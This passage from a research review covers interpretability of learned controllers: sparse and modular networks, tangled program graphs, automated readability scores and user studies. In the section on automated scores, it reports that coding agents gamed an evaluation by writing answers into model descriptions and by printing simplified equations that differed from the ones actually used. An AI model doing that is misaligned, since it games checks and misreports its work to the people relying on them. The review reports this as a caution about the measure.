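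However, penalising connections also raised modularity on a task with no natural parts. The task was to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. A network can therefore have distinct groups of connections just because connections are penalised, so a high Q doesn't show that the groups do different jobs. Even on the original task, 44 per cent of the runs with the penalty did not separate the left inputs from the right.

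### Sparse networks that play games

Soligo and colleagues applied a similar cost to deep reinforcement learning. Their policies had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and each neuron had an imaginary position that affected only its cost. Leaving out one tuning constant, the penalty is:

```
cost = λ × sum over connections of log(1 + distance × |weight|)
```

λ sets how much the penalty matters relative to reward. At distance 1, two weights of size 1 add 2 × log 2, or about 1.39, to the penalty, while one weight of size 2 adds log 3, or about 1.10. The penalty therefore favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. It also favours short connections, because a weight of 1 adds 0.69 at distance 1 and 1.39 at distance 3. Training sometimes swaps neurons' positions to shorten the important connections.

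The agents moved through small grids to reach a goal or the right key, sometimes while avoiding moving obstacles. As λ increased, the networks split into one module for each axis of movement. One module read the horizontal coordinates and chose between left and right, while another handled up and down.

Soligo and colleagues tested these modules by setting every weight in one of them to −50, which effectively disables it. This reduced forward and backward moves by 83 per cent in one network, and up and down moves by 95 per cent in another. In the tasks with moving obstacles, disabling a module lowered the success rate but did not increase the proportion of actions that ended in failure, so the remaining module could evidently still produce sensible actions. These results are much better evidence that the modules function separately than a network diagram would be.

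In a network with a weaker penalty, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91 per cent, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42 per cent. Separation also reduced the average return, which at the point where modules appeared was 11.4 and 12.5 per cent lower in the two obstacle tasks but only 0.8 per cent lower in the key task. The networks had at least about 90 per cent fewer weights.

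As in the obstacle course, the inputs already suggested how to divide the work. The agents received coordinates instead of pixels, and each axis had its own actions. In Pong, where the paddle moves along only one axis, the same method produced a single module. It still helped the researchers notice that the policy relied heavily on the opponent's position. A new policy trained without that input performed almost as well. The penalty can make a policy easier to inspect without dividing it into parts.

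### Sparse language models

The most detailed results on sparse training come from transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

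They then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall accuracy at predicting code. Performance on a task stayed intact when they replaced everything outside its circuit with average values, but fell severely when they removed the circuit.

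One circuit closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, but its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so it is not completely separate from other tasks.

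Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes.

Sparse circuits can also mislead. Jacob Drori repeated the main experiments in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) and mostly found smaller circuits too. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, following a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when". That circuit had about 30 nodes and was right more than 95 per cent of the time, while a genuine pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. The search can therefore assemble a mechanism from pieces that the full model uses differently. Drori attributes the problem to the search method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

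Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later avoided this problem in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* by studying one weight at a time. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for only 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

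The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that such models are still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and take substantially more computation to train. The size limit may matter less for game-playing policies, since the original DQN has only about 1.7 million weights.

### Separate structure without separate jobs

Making a network sparse after training may not help. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70 per cent of the weights from an image-recognition transformer, which doubled a measure of how modular its weights were. But the circuits for recognising particular classes took up about 15 per cent of the nodes before pruning and slightly more afterwards. This network had already learned how to distribute its computation before it was pruned, whereas Gao and colleagues' models were trained under the sparsity restriction.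 That may explain the different results, although the two studies also used different tasks.

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, measured how structurally separate two modules must be before they specialise. Each module received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. In principle, each module can recognise its own digit and send the other module only a single bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

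Each module had 100 neurons, so up to 10,000 connections could run in each direction. If p is the share of these connections that exist, Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p), which gives:

| Q | Share of possible connections | Connections in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 17.6% | about 1,760 |
| 0.40 | 11.1% | about 1,110 |
| 0.49 | 1.0% | about 100 |

At a modularity (Q) of 0.35, the modules showed little or no specialisation. By two of three measures, specialisation began to rise only above 0.49, when fewer than 100 connections remained between the modules in each direction. A diagram of the network would therefore show two obvious modules long before they had separate functions.

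In their 2025 experiments, Béna and Goodman also found that modules specialised less when the two digits tended to be the same, because knowing one digit then helped to guess the other. Modules specialised more when neurons or connections were scarce. If both modules saw both digits, they specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise both.

In some of Béna and Goodman's networks, each module produced its own answer and the module with the highest output decided. These modules specialised less than modules with a shared output, and one of them often made most of the decisions. Teams in a tangled program graph choose between programs in much the same way, by bidding, so they may also specialise less. But their programs are small and read few pixels, which should encourage specialisation. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, especially since Béna and Goodman used gradient training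 and only two modules.

But competition can also lead parts of a network to specialize. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes networks in which groups of neurons compete for inputs during training. The groups came to respond to different classes of input, with little loss of accuracy. By contrast, forcing the weights into clusters reduced accuracy and did not give the clusters meaningful roles. The effect of competition may therefore depend mainly on what the modules compete for.

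### What team selection rewards

In tangled program graphs, evolution scores whole teams, which can protect specialists. Suppose a test has 90 frames in a corridor and 10 at a corner, and one program gives the right action only in the corridor and another only at the corner. Scored alone, they would get 90 and 10, and selection would probably delete the second program and keep several copies of the first. As a team, they can score 100 if each wins the bidding on its own frames, so team selection favours keeping both.

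But the same score doesn't require bids that a person can describe. Here are two invented teams, each with one program for moving forward and one for turning:

| Frame | Team 1: forward | Team 1: turn | Team 2: forward | Team 2: turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor, dark | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Open floor, bright | 3 | 1 | 13 | 11 |
| Wall ahead, dark | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Wall ahead, bright | 3 | 5 | 13 | 15 |

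Both teams go forward on open floor and turn at a wall. In team 1, the turning program bids high when there is a wall, so its job is easy to name. In team 2, the turning program bids 11 on bright open floor and 5 at a dark wall, so it looks more like a light detector. The light doesn't affect the team's decisions because it raises both programs' bids by 10.

More generally, adding the same function of the frame to every bid in a team doesn't change the team's behaviour. Someone reading a team should therefore look at the differences between bids instead of studying each program alone. In both teams above, the turning bid minus the forward bid is −2 on open floor and 2 at a wall.

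Sharing programs between teams might make the meaning of their bids more consistent. If the turning program from team 2 joined a team whose other members ignored the light, it would win too often in bright rooms, and that team would score worse. Testing this hypothesis would require comparing shared programs with ones that belong to a single team.

### What depends on using programs

Most of these causes are not specific to programs. Changing goals and connection costs produce separable parts in evolved networks, and sparse training does so in networks trained with gradients. Lexicase selection needs a population and a separate score for each task, but the population's members could be neural networks instead of programs.

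Tangled program graphs guarantee some structural separation, but this comes mainly from the graph and its rules rather than from the programs. Small networks could make the bids instead, as the competing modules in Nolfi's robots did.

Researchers could also apply the connection cost to program graphs by making evolution favour policies that read fewer pixels or use fewer programs, as well as those that score well. Kelly and Heywood's control with random scores suggests that graphs don't grow large without a benefit, but it doesn't show that successful graphs are as simple as they could be.

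A direct test would evolve two kinds of graph on the same task, one built from short programs and the other from small networks that read equally few inputs. Both would use the same bidding rules and selection, and each would be evolved with and without a penalty for connections. Researchers could then remove each part and measure how selective the damage was. If both kinds of graph divided into separable parts equally well, the advantage of programs would be that people can read each part more easily, not that learning divides the work differently.

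## What do measurements without human subjects show?

The best way to find out whether people can read a controller is to ask them to, but such tests are slow and expensive. Some researchers have therefore looked for measurements a computer can make, such as how long a policy takes to run or whether a language model can describe it.

### Running time and file size

Kohler and colleagues measured about 40,000 policies for 16 tasks. About 35,000 were for simple control problems, 5,000 for simulated robots, and 400 for Atari games in which the policy receives a list of objects instead of the screen.

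Simpler policies were trained to copy deep networks that already played well. The simplest method fits the copy to recordings of the network's own games. It worked worse than letting the copy play, recording what the network would have done in each situation the copy reached, and refitting the copy to everything recorded so far. This is probably because a copy's mistakes lead it into situations the network never reaches.

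The copies were linear rules, decision trees with 4 to 128 nodes, oblique trees and small networks. Each test in an oblique tree compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold, while an ordinary tree tests one input at a time.

Kohler and colleagues then "unfolded" each policy, rewriting it as plain Python that performs one operation after another. They used the running time of one decision to estimate the effort of tracing that decision by hand, and the file size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy, which covers both aspects of simulatability. Without unfolding, policies of the same kind got almost the same measurements regardless of size.

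The two measures can easily rank controllers differently. A deep tree runs quickly because it follows one branch per decision, but its file contains every branch. A small network uses all its weights for every decision but fits into a few formulas.

Trees ran faster than networks, but networks could have smaller files than trees with a similar number of parameters. No kind of policy offered the best balance of score and simplicity on every task. A network did so for Lunar Lander and a tree for Pong, whichever measure of simplicity was used. Only fairly simple policies solved Pong, perhaps because a simple policy is less likely to pick up accidental details of the expert's play. No policy solved Seaquest, where the list of objects contains 180 numbers.

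Kohler and colleagues also tried to predict a policy's running time and file size from properties of the task. The number of inputs accounted for 81 per cent of the total importance for running time and 36 per cent for file size. Both measures therefore depend a lot on how someone chose to describe the task.

### What time and size miss

Neither measure accounts for meaning. Replacing `s[0]` with `position` throughout the Mountain Car policy makes it easier to read but lengthens the file. A person can hardly estimate a tangent, but a computer calculates it with a single function call.

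It is also unclear whether to trust running time or file size. Kohler and colleagues argue that running time agrees with user studies in which people found trees easier than equations, and that file size agrees with Lipton's point that a compact network can be easier to take in than a deep tree. Either ranking of trees and networks would therefore have counted as support for the measure that produced it.

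These measurements did not cover evolved programs. A tangled program graph would probably look like a tree, with a short running time, because only the teams on the path run, and a large file that includes every hitchhiker. Dead code would add to both measures unless someone removed it first, although a reader can skip it. Unfolding a graph can also duplicate teams, a problem that trees don't have. If five programs point to the same team, the unfolded file may contain that team five times, but a reader has to work it out only once.

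A short program can also be easy to read but hard to understand. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) examines programs that language models evolved for packing items into as few containers as possible. Although the programs' inventors had described such programs as fairly interpretable, nobody could have predicted from the code that two of them would beat a standard packing rule, and the study's researchers came to understand one of these two only by watching it run.

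### Rebuilding a program from a description

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that does depend on meaning. Their LINT score uses one language model to explain a program in ordinary English and another to rebuild the program from the explanation alone:

```
LINT = average over programs of match(original, rebuilt program)
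```

The match score compares the two programs' behavior rather than their code, and it is 1 if they behave identically. The second model makes five attempts for each program, and only the best one counts.

The explanation must not go through the code line by line or use programming jargon. Otherwise the first model could list the weights of a neural network, and the second could rebuild the network from them without any explanation. A third model checks for jargon, and if it finds any, the first model writes a new explanation.

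Bashir and colleagues tested the score on programs they had reason to think were hard to read. They took ten C programs for textbook tasks, such as sorting a list or finding prime numbers, and compared them with programs for the same tasks that had won a contest for unreadable code. When they used GPT-4, the ordinary programs all scored 1 and the contest entries all scored 0.

They also tested policies for MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and fight. Here they made the policies harder to read by adding lines that have no effect. For the synthesised policies, they added 10 lines and then 23, and for the human-written ones 38 and then 71:

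| Policies | What had to match | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 synthesised | Actions | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| 20 synthesised | Results of matches | 84% | 70.5% | 49% |
| 10 human-written | Actions | 98% | 92% | 85% |
| 10 human-written | Results of matches | 95% | 84% | 80% |

The scores fell as expected. Another synthesised policy, picked at random from the same collection, took the same action as the original 73.3 per cent of the time and had the same result in 61.5 per cent of matches. With 23 useless lines, the explanation was no better than this random pick.

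This is good evidence that LINT responds to clutter, but a person can delete clutter. Evolved programs should go through the usual simplification before anyone scores them this way.

The result for the C programs has another weakness. If an explanation mentions prime numbers, any good language model can write the program without needing the rest. In *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), for example, a model asked to predict the output of a function named `binomialCoefficient` used the well-known formula instead of following the code. An evolved program that subtracts one pixel from another has no helpful name or textbook purpose, so it would be a much harder test.

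### When the reader gets better

Language models have become far better at reading code since Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4, and even some small ones now do better than students. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, asked several models to predict the output of 20 short functions that 50 computer science students had worked on in an earlier study. A reasoning model with about seven billion weights, released in January 2025, was right 64 per cent of the time on the original code and 56 per cent on the most heavily disguised version, compared with 40 and 31 per cent for the students.

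A high LINT score from a strong model is therefore weak evidence that a person could follow the program. A low score has become more informative, because most people probably won't understand a program that a strong model can't. Bashir and colleagues point out one exception, a program written in a language that is unfamiliar to the model but that the program's users know well.

The type of model matters as well as its strength. Le and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to do badly on the same tasks as the students, but there was almost no such relationship for models tuned to follow instructions or write code. Anyone who uses a language model in place of people should first check that the same tasks are difficult for both.

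Bashir and colleagues also warned against optimising for LINT. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) later used a different score much like this. They had coding agents invent statistical models that predict a number from a table of data. Each model had to print a description of itself, and GPT-4o answered questions about the model from that description. On questions the agents had not seen, ordinary linear regression scored 0.69 and a leading black-box method scored 0.17.

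Some of the agents' models did much better on the questions used during development than on new ones. Singh and colleagues often found the answers written into the descriptions. Other models printed a simple equation but used a more complicated one to make predictions, so a reader could understand the description and still be wrong about the model. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score reflects what people can understand.

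A language model may also predict a classifier's output correctly without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that sorts short biographies by profession. The classifier got half of the test texts wrong, so always giving the true answer would score 0.5. On several sets of texts, the models scored above 0.7 with neither an explanation nor any examples of the classifier's decisions, so they must have reproduced at least 40 per cent of its mistakes. Adding explanations usually raised the scores only slightly.

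Hiding the names of the categories didn't solve the problem. The best "explanation" then was one that revealed which name belonged to which category but contained nothing about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation like this in every test as a check, and using more examples of the classifier's mistakes.

The same advice applies to policies. A language model that can work out how to get out of the valley in Mountain Car can predict most of a good policy's actions without reading the policy. A better test would use situations where the policy does something a good player would not, such as when the labyrinth agent detours through room 22.

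### Structure and performance in 2048

*Can Explainability Metrics Improve Genetic Programming?* (Paul, Plump and colleagues, 2026) measured the evolved rules themselves. The rules form policies for playing 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides all the tiles on a 4 × 4 board in one of four directions and equal tiles merge. Each policy is a list of rules such as "move right if that gains more points than moving left", and the first rule whose condition is true determines the move.

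They first tested whether policies with similar rules score similarly. They removed rules that never applied and rotated each policy so that its most frequent move was down. They then counted the edits needed to turn one policy into another and measured how much structure the two shared. Neither measure predicted how similar the scores were. This makes sense, because changing a single term can ruin a policy while leaving nearly all of its structure intact.

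Two other measures were much more useful. *Move entropy* is a measure of how evenly a policy uses the four directions:

```
H = −Σ p(direction) × log₂ p(direction)
```

It is 0 if the policy always moves in the same direction, about 1.58 if it uses three directions equally, and 2 if it uses all four equally. *First-direction agreement* measures whether a rule tests the direction in which it moves. The rule "move right if moving right gains more than moving left" agrees, but "move right if moving down is possible" does not. The measure weights each condition by how often it contributes to a move. If two agreeing conditions contribute to 40 and 30 per cent of moves and a third disagrees, the policy's agreement is 0.7.

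Together, these two measures explained over 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Move entropy is probably related to performance partly because a policy that keeps pushing in one direction soon gets stuck. Move entropy also describes how the policy plays, so nobody could calculate it from the rules alone.

Paul and colleagues used the other measure to improve evolution. They added a mutation that changes the first direction in a condition to match the rule's move, and ran evolution 50 times with it and 50 times without. They took the policy with the highest average best tile from each run, and the mean of these averages was 1,021 with the mutation and 927 without it (p ≈ 0.0003). The comparison doesn't include a mutation that changes the first direction at random, so some of the improvement may come from changing directions more often rather than from matching them to the rule's move.

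This is still a practical use of interpretability, because a pattern in the rules suggested a change that worked. This use was possible because people had chosen building blocks with a clear meaning, such as the points gained by a move. If an evolved program compares raw pixels instead, its conditions don't mention a direction that could match its action.

### How hard it is to answer a question about a model

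Computer scientists have a more general way to compare models, which is to ask how much work a computer needs to explain a decision. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, did this for models that answer yes or no based on inputs that are each 0 or 1:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear rule | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the inputs that reverses the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
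| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| Does this set of inputs guarantee the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

"Fast" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no known method is fast for every model of that kind, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

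Suppose an agent turns if 4 × (wall ahead) + 2 × (wall on the left) + (darkness) is at least 4. When all three inputs are 1, the total is 7. Removing the wall ahead lowers it to 3, so one change is enough to stop the turn. With any linear rule, one can find the fewest inputs to change by starting with the one that contributes most. In a network, the effect of one input may depend on all the others, so this shortcut can fail. Trying every set of five inputs out of 300 instead would take nearly 20 billion attempts.

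Trees and linear rules are easier than networks overall, but neither of the two is easier than the other on every question. Barceló and colleagues also show that, for a restricted type of network and under a further assumption, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6.

These results concern the worst case and cover single decisions rather than a model's overall behaviour. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition captures what people mean by interpretability.

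Kohler and colleagues measured something similar in practice by timing software that proves statements about small networks. For Lunar Lander, a useful statement would be that the policy never pushes the lander towards the ground when it is already close. They generated 500 random statements per task, each of the form "no state in this range leads to these actions", and counted the time only when the software proved the statement. The time rose roughly exponentially as the networks became larger and slower.

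The experiment left out trees because they need different software, so it doesn't show whether trees are easier to verify. Even with a proof that the lander won't push downwards near the ground, a person may still not understand why it won't.

### Teams of simple parts

A collection of simple models can be much harder to explain than any of its members. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied groups of models that decide by voting. They considered the same four questions, plus one about how much credit each input deserves. All five were hard to answer even when every model in the group was tiny.

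A group of just two linear rules is enough to make the first three questions hard. A group of decision trees is easier to explain if it has only a few trees, because a computer can go through every combination of end points. Three trees with 100 end points each have a million combinations, but ten such trees have 10²⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when interpretability matters.

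Their theorems do not directly cover a tangled program graph, where the highest bid wins and nobody votes. But the same difficulty can arise with just three programs. Suppose a team has eight inputs, each either 0 or 1, with the values 15, 22, 14, 26, 32, 9, 16 and 8. T is the total value of the inputs that are 1, and the programs bid as follows:

```
forward:  T − 53
back:     53 − T
turn:     0.5
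```

The agent goes forward if T is above 53 and back if T is below 53. It turns only if T is exactly 53, as when the inputs worth 22, 14, 9 and 8 are on. The agent can therefore turn only if some of the eight values add up to 53. Checking whether any do is the subset-sum problem, which Bassan and colleagues also use in their proof for linear rules. Eight inputs have only 256 combinations, but a hundred have about 10³⁰, and no known method is fast for every list of large numbers.

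Each of the three bids is trivial to understand alone, but comparing them is difficult. A team with only two linear bids would not have this problem, because the difference between the bids is itself a linear rule.

Evolved programs are often nonlinear, so even a single program can be hard to analyse. With inputs of 0 and 1, multiplication works like "and", and subtracting from 1 works like "not". A long enough program can therefore represent any logical formula, as a network can. In the worst case, such programs have no advantage over networks on these questions.

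Real controllers may be far from the worst case, especially if they read few inputs. The root team of the two-legged runner uses only the obstacle's number, two joint angles and a speed. With five obstacles and 100 possible values for each angle and the speed, there are five million combinations. A computer could check them all quickly to answer any question about the runner's choice of path. A labyrinth team with four average context programs is also small, but it reads about 145 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be more than 10⁴³ combinations, so a computer would need a shortcut.

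## Do people understand decomposed policies better?

No published study seems to have asked people to compare an evolved program graph with a convolutional policy. The closest experiments use decision trees, written rules, short programs and small ordinary networks. Most of these policies drive a simulated car or play a simple game, and their input is usually a short list of named quantities instead of an image.

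Some researchers still call their policies readable without testing whether people can understand them. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) searched for short programs that schedule jobs on factory machines. They call the programs human-readable and had ChatGPT explain one of them, but they left experiments with people to future work.

### Predicting, explaining, noticing mistakes and trusting

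A person may understand a policy well enough to do one thing with it but not another. A program for Pong makes a good example. It comes from Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, INTERPRETER, fits a decision tree to the actions of a deep network and rewrites the tree as a short Python program. With the variables renamed, the Pong program is:

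```
if own_y − ball_y ≤ −0.59:
    if ball_x ≤ −0.61:               up
    else if own_y − ball_y ≤ −0.81:  down
    else:                            stay
else if ball_x ≤ 0.05:
    if opponent_y ≤ 0.25:            down
    else:                            up
else if ball_x − ball_y > −0.20
        and own_y − ball_y > −0.43:  up
else:                                stay
```

A reader can predict the next move in a few seconds. Suppose the agent's paddle is at 0.2, the ball and the opponent are both at 0.6, and the ball is on the opponent's side, at x = −0.3. The first test fails, because 0.2 − 0.6 is −0.4. The ball is to the left of 0.05 and the opponent's position is above 0.25, so the paddle moves up.

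*Explaining* the move is harder. Vertical positions on a screen normally increase towards the bottom, so the paddle moves up even though the ball is below it. Nothing in the program shows why this would help.

*Noticing a mistake* is a different skill from tracing the agent's moves. While the ball is on the left, the agent chooses its direction based on the opponent, not the ball. A reader could trace a hundred moves correctly without realising that this rule will fail if the opponent stops following the ball.

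*Trusting* the program is separate, because people can trust a flawed policy or distrust a good one. An experiment that measures one of these four things may therefore reveal little about the others.

### Working out a decision by hand

Most of the evidence is about how well people can predict what a policy will do. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a moving cart: a decision tree, a decision list (a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action) and a neural network. People used the tree and the list more efficiently than the network and rated them more helpful (p < 0.001 for both).

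The trees in such experiments can differ from the ones that learned the task. Silva and colleagues train trees whose tests combine several weighted inputs and give a value that varies smoothly between 0 and 1, because gradient training can't adjust a yes-or-no answer. They then keep only the input with the largest weight in each test. For example, training might produce the test "is 0.6 × velocity + 0.5 × angle above 0.3?" The conversion drops the angle and divides the threshold by 0.6, which leaves "is the velocity above 0.5?" At a velocity of 0.4 and an angle of 0.5, the original sum is 0.49, so the conversion changes the answer from yes to no. Someone who understands the converted tree therefore understands the agent only if the agent uses that tree.

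*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports that this kind of conversion sometimes ruins a policy's performance, and presents trees whose tests become discrete during training. Their leaves contain short formulas instead of fixed actions. In a tree for Lunar Lander, one leaf sets the main engine to 2.1 × angle + 0.2 and the side engines to 9.8 × angle − 0.5. At an angle of 0.1, these formulas give 0.41 and 0.48.

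The same paper describes an experiment with 34 people, divided between two simulated driving tasks. Each person worked with a tree, a written version of a tree and a neural network. For each model, they calculated the output for three sets of inputs. Every output consisted of an acceleration and a lane change, so a person could score up to six on each model.

People calculated the tree's outputs more accurately than the network's (p < 0.05). They were also faster with both versions of the tree and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001). The results were similar for the two driving tasks.

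These results are believable because a tree skips most of its calculations in any one decision. On a simulated stretch of the I-94 motorway in Michigan, a tree with four leaves and 49 adjustable numbers scored 911, and a network with 46 scored 907. If the tree is balanced, one decision takes two comparisons and four multiplications. A network with 19 inputs, two hidden units and two outputs also has 46 adjustable numbers, and it needs 42 multiplications. The participants may have worked with models of other sizes, but policies of similar size and performance can require very different amounts of calculation.

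People may not find tangled program graphs as easy as these trees. A graph also skips many of its teams, but every program in a team it visits has to bid before one can win. The simplest successful Atari champion runs 116 instructions per decision, compared with 42 multiplications for the small network. People might well do better with the network on this kind of test.

The participants did not improve with practice. They were most accurate and fastest on the first of the three sets of inputs, perhaps because they got tired later or because the first set came from early in the drive, when there were fewer cars. A picture of the traffic situation didn't help significantly either, and accuracy was slightly lower with it for all three models. The picture may not have helped because calculating an output was mainly arithmetic, which people can do without thinking about cars.

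The participants also predicted single outputs rather than where the car would go. An acceleration of 0.41 may mean little to someone who doesn't know the car's speed and the scale of the controls. The paper acknowledges that numerical outputs such as steering angles may need further processing before ordinary users can interpret them.

### One policy in four formats

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a larger experiment that comes closer to testing whether people can predict a policy's behaviour. Its 231 participants, recruited online, saw a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. After a one-minute introduction, they watched four eight-second clips and chose from five options what the car would do next. They then did the same kind of task with an explanation of the policy.

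Each person received one of four explanations: a decision tree, a plain-English description, a simplified and indented version of that description, or a program made of if-else statements. All four explained the same policy, so the experiment compared formats rather than policies, and it did not include a neural network.

Besides counting correct answers, the researchers calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

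```
score = sum over tasks with the explanation of (confidence × result)
      − sum over tasks without it of (confidence × result)
```

The result is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence ranges from 0.2 to 1. Suppose someone first gets two of four predictions right, always with a confidence of 0.6, for a total of 0. With the explanation, the same person gets three right with a confidence of 0.8, for a total of 0.8 × (3 − 1) = 1.6. The score is the increase from the first total to the second, which is 1.6. An explanation that makes people more confident in wrong answers gets a lower score.

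The main differences between formats were:

| What the researchers measured | Better format | Worse format | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions out of four | Tree | Simplified text | 1.26 |
| Correct predictions out of four | Tree | Original text | 1.14 |
| Confidence score | Tree | Simplified text | 2.52 |
| Confidence score | Program | Simplified text | 1.41 |
| Rated usefulness | Simplified text | Tree | 29.1 |
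| Rated usefulness | Simplified text | Program | 47.6 |

People predicted the car's actions better with the tree than with the simplified text, but they rated the text as more useful. They found the program harder to use than any other format.

The results also depended on readers' experience with computer science. People with little experience predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program, while those with more experience found trees and programs more attractive. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task, and another wrote that it made them second-guess their initial choice. The program contained the same logic as the tree, so the policy itself can't have been the problem.

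Programming experience doesn't make it easy to trace code either. Le and colleagues reused answers from students who had traced code, and most of those answers were wrong, even though the students were tracing ordinary functions without the unlabelled registers and arbitrary constants of evolved programs.

### Trees and rules that copy another policy

People can also read a simple copy of a policy instead of the policy itself. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) includes a small experiment with logic programs extracted from neural policies. Participants used a program to predict which of two angles the robot's policy would produce, or answered that they were not sure. They scored above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They tended to be more accurate when they found the programs helpful, unlike in the motorway experiment.

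This suggests that people can make some use of rules taken from a network. But someone who knows how to steer might beat chance without any rules, so the experiment would be more convincing with a comparison group that received no rules. The paper calls the study minimal and recommends more thorough ones.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to the convolutional policies in Atari. Qian and Zhao trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man from the screen and used a convolutional network to reduce each observation to 16 numbers. They calculated how much each number contributed to the agent's choices and looked for states on the border between two actions. They found 36 such states, one for each pair of the nine actions. They then fitted simple models, including a decision tree, to the agent's actions in these states.

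A decision in the tree for their PPO agent works like this:

```
Is feature 12 at most 14,173.283?   8,493.874 → yes
Is feature 4 at most 2,304.729?       530.958 → yes
Is feature 2 at most 6,694.608?     5,753.206 → yes
Take action 7
```

Almost anyone could follow these steps. But Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features have no known meaning, so a person could trace every decision without learning whether the agent was chasing food or running from a ghost.

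Qian and Zhao gave such a tree to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, who used it to infer the action in four game states. They recorded accuracy, response time and trust, but their main text doesn't report the results. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehensibility and trust. The experiment didn't test any other model, so even perfect accuracy would not show that the tree was easier to understand than the network.

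A reader also has to know how closely a copy matches the original. In the game RoadRunner, one tree scored higher than the DQN agent it was copied from but took the same action in only 54.7 per cent of states. Someone who understood the tree perfectly and used it to predict the agent's actions would be wrong in almost half of states.

Even a program that copies a policy exactly may be harder to understand than the original. Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to copy a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which is to apply 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program always takes the same action as the rule, but one of its tests is whether the nitrogen value minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. An agronomist confirmed that the inputs the program relies on make sense, but most people would probably still find the expert's rule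 easier to understand.

### Opinions about readability

Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four types of policy for Pong. One consisted of polynomials, and the others used logical rules or a tree program from INTERPRETER. The practitioners scored each policy from 0 to 10 on explainability, interpretability, trust and ease of correction. The tree program scored highest in every category.

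These are opinions about how easy the policies look. The instructions said that participants only needed to understand the principle of each policy, not read it carefully. Participants didn't have to predict a move. None of the four policies was a neural network. The questionnaire also asked for participants' names, which may have encouraged politeness towards the researchers who contacted them. If participants saw the unedited Pong program, the policy they rated highest for trust depends on the opponent's paddle.

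Trust can also depend on factors unrelated to the explanation. In the motorway experiment, the introductory video showed the car either crashing or reaching the finish line, though the same policy drove the car in both. People who saw the successful drive had a better attitude towards the explanation, but the video did not significantly affect how well participants predicted the car's actions.

People's opinions about broad types of model are fairly consistent. Kohler and colleagues cite three user studies, from 2010 and 2011, that all favour trees over equations. Opinions about individual formulas are less consistent.

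*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* fitted a linear model to people's survey answers, so that genetic programming could estimate a formula's readability during evolution. Custode and Iacca later adopted this measure. It gives a formula the same score for every reader, although an engineer may find a logarithm more natural than a nurse does.

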